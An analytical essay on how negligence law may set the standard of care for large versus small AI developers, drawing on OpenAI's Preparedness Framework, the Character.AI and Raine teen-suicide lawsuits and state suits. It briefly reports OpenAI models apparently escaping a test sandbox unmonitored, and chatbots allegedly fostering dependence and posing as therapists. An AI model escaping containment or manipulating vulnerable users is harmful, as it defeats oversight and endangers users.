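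OpenAI has also asked for stricter laws. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company wanted California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The state's existing frontier law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's request would make it awkward for the company to argue that such monitoring is unreasonable, though it doesn't prove that the company was careless before.

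### A developer's own policies as evidence

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published policy for classifying and managing the risks of its models. Bonta alleges that the company failed to do the continuous monitoring this policy called for. He can use the policy to show that OpenAI misled the public, since a company that says it monitors its tests but does not may have deceived its customers even if the monitoring was unnecessary.

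A negligence plaintiff would use the policy differently, to help show that OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable. The policy is good evidence that OpenAI recognised a danger and thought monitoring was a practical way to reduce it. But it should not determine the standard of care. Suppose two developers run the same model overnight with nobody watching. One has a written policy requiring constant monitoring, and the other has no safety policy. The danger and the cost of monitoring are the same, so if one is careless, the other is too. If the written policy set the standard, only the developer that had thought about the problem would be liable.

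Such a rule would encourage developers to write vague policies. It would also penalize companies for promising more than reasonable care requires, as some employers do for their staff. Small developers would face the least legal risk if they had no policy. A court can avoid these problems by treating a policy as one piece of evidence about the danger and the available precautions, and by letting the jury consider it in cases against other developers that could have read it.

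A large developer's safety policy can have more legal force than a start-up's. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched a new coding model, the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported the claim and described those commitments as legally binding under SB 53. A company that must have a safety framework under that law may therefore violate the law by failing to follow its framework. A start-up's policy is voluntary, although the start-up can still face legal consequences for lying about it.

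The non-profits that sued five developers rely on what the companies' leaders have said about AI in general. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

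Statements like these show that the speakers knew AI could be dangerous, but are weak evidence about any particular accident. A jury could not use Amodei's 25% figure to decide whether a test environment needed a second firewall. The warning about insurance is more informative, because it supports the argument that even a very large developer may be unable to pay for the worst harm it could cause. The lawsuit names no small developers. A start-up's founder may share Amodei's beliefs without having been interviewed about them.

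### Two cases about chatbots and teenagers

The cases closest to ordinary negligence concern harm to people who used chatbots. Two of them involve developers of very different sizes.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the start-up behind the Character.AI chatbot service, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her lawyers said the service had few, if any, mechanisms to protect him or to tell an adult about the conversations, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Garcia also said the chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist. On her account, then, reasonable care meant adding protections for children and not misrepresenting the product.

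Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Complaint* includes negligence and strict liability claims, both for the product's design and for failure to warn. They object more to features OpenAI included than to anything it left out. They call Adam's death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices" and say that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, launched GPT-4o with features intended to make users psychologically dependent, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. On their account, reasonable care would have meant launching a chatbot without those features.

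Neither family's argument seems to depend on the size of the developer. A ten-person company can stop its chatbot from claiming to be a psychotherapist, and leaving out a feature that encourages dependence costs no more for a small company than for a large one, apart from lost revenue. (The lost revenue is a weak excuse if the feature makes money by keeping vulnerable teenagers talking.)

Alerting an adult is more expensive, but the cost mostly grows with the number of users. Suppose one user in 1,000 triggers an alert each week, and a trained reviewer needs ten minutes to decide how to respond. A service with 20 million users would have 20,000 alerts a week and need about 83 full-time reviewers. A service with 20,000 users would have 20 alerts a week, which would take one reviewer a little over three hours. The small service would have more trouble paying to develop software that detects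 dangerous conversations, since that cost is largely fixed, but it may be able to buy the software from another company.

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is mainly about causation. In a November 2025 court filing, the company called Adam's death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

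The 100 referrals show that OpenAI had taken a precaution, and a jury might think it was enough. But the Raines can reply that if the chatbot referred Adam to someone else that many times, OpenAI should have designed it to do something stronger than repeat the advice. A small developer whose chatbot behaved the same way would face the same argument.

### Google's part in the Garcia case

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders (Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas) and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

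The case then ended without a ruling on what reasonable care required. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with the start-up, its founders and Google. The same defendants settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

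Companies settle for many reasons, so the agreement does not show that the start-up was careless or that Google was responsible for its chatbot. But a victim can hope to collect more with Google as a defendant, because a start-up may have little money left after a few lawsuits, whereas Google could pay almost any sum a jury would award for one death. If courts make a large company share liability for a start-up it is closely involved with, the large company also has a reason to examine the start-up's safety before getting involved.

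However, the large company's resources should not raise the standard for the start-up. If Character.AI needed better protections for children, that was because children were using it, and it would have needed them just as much if its founders had never worked at Google. Whether Google should pay any damages depends on its own conduct, although its money affects whether Garcia could collect them.

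Few start-ups have such a close connection with a rich company. If an independent company with $3 million had released the same chatbot, Garcia could have made the same argument about reasonable care, but a lawyer working for a share of the damages might have turned her down.

### What courts have yet to decide

The Raine case has not reached trial either. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. Coordination lets one judge decide early questions for the whole group, such as what OpenAI must disclose. Those decisions will probably influence cases against other developers too.

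Two lawsuits, one in state court and one in federal court, arose from the suicide of a ChatGPT user named Soelberg and the death of another person, Adams. The federal judge, Seeborg, doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. Courthouse News reports that he wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the defendant's "knowledge, actual or constructive" of the risk, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself might differ from the risk of his harming Adams.

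Constructive knowledge is what a defendant should have known, so it is an objective standard. A small company that launches a companion chatbot for teenagers today should know about the danger of suicide, given the publicity these cases have had. Actual knowledge can differ between companies. If OpenAI has studied thousands of conversations in which users became violent towards others, it may have had to warn people about that danger earlier than a start-up would.

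OpenAI makes a related argument in a Florida case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. A developer with a billion users almost certainly has some murderers among them, but that fact is little help in judging any one conversation. Greater size therefore makes the general danger easier to foresee, but not necessarily the individual crime.

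Some cases may fail before a jury considers reasonable care. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health. If a court takes a similar view of some plaintiffs in an AI case, the developer will win against them regardless of its size or how careless it was.

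State governments may get an answer sooner. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its complaint about the cyberattack. Florida's suit, filed in June, alleges negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Because it alleges negligence, it could produce a ruling on whether a very large developer took reasonable care, unlike the Hugging Face case.

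### What jurors may make of a large defendant

The Raines have asked for a jury. In California, a defendant facing a claim for punitive damages can ask the judge to keep evidence of its wealth from jurors until they have decided whether it is liable and whether its conduct was bad enough to punish. This helps stop jurors from raising the standard of care for a rich company, a practice the Colorado court condemned in the case of the burnt cart, though they may still know roughly how rich OpenAI is.

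Jurors might be harder on OpenAI because it is wealthy, or because they expect more from a company than from a person. If wealth is the reason, they would probably be more lenient with an AI start-up that has little money, but not with a billionaire who adapts models as a hobby. If they expect more from any company, the start-up would get no leniency, but an ordinary hobbyist might.

Expecting more from a company is easier to defend because a company can have one employee check another's work and write down what to do when an alarm goes off, which someone working alone cannot easily do. This is a reason to ask whether a particular check was available and worth its cost, but it doesn't mean that every company should have prevented every accident. Before jurors decide whether a defendant was negligent, a judge could ask them to identify the precaution it should have taken.

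Juries may have few chances to consider a small developer, because plaintiffs have good financial reasons to sue large ones. All the AI lawsuits described here, including the one against Character Technologies, have at least one very large company among the defendants. Courts may therefore decide what reasonable care means for AI in cases where the defendant could afford almost any precaution. When a start-up is eventually sued alone, the lawyers will dispute whether those decisions apply to smaller developers. The court will find this easier to resolve if the earlier judges explained whether a precaution was necessary because the product was dangerous or because of something that only a large company knew or could do.
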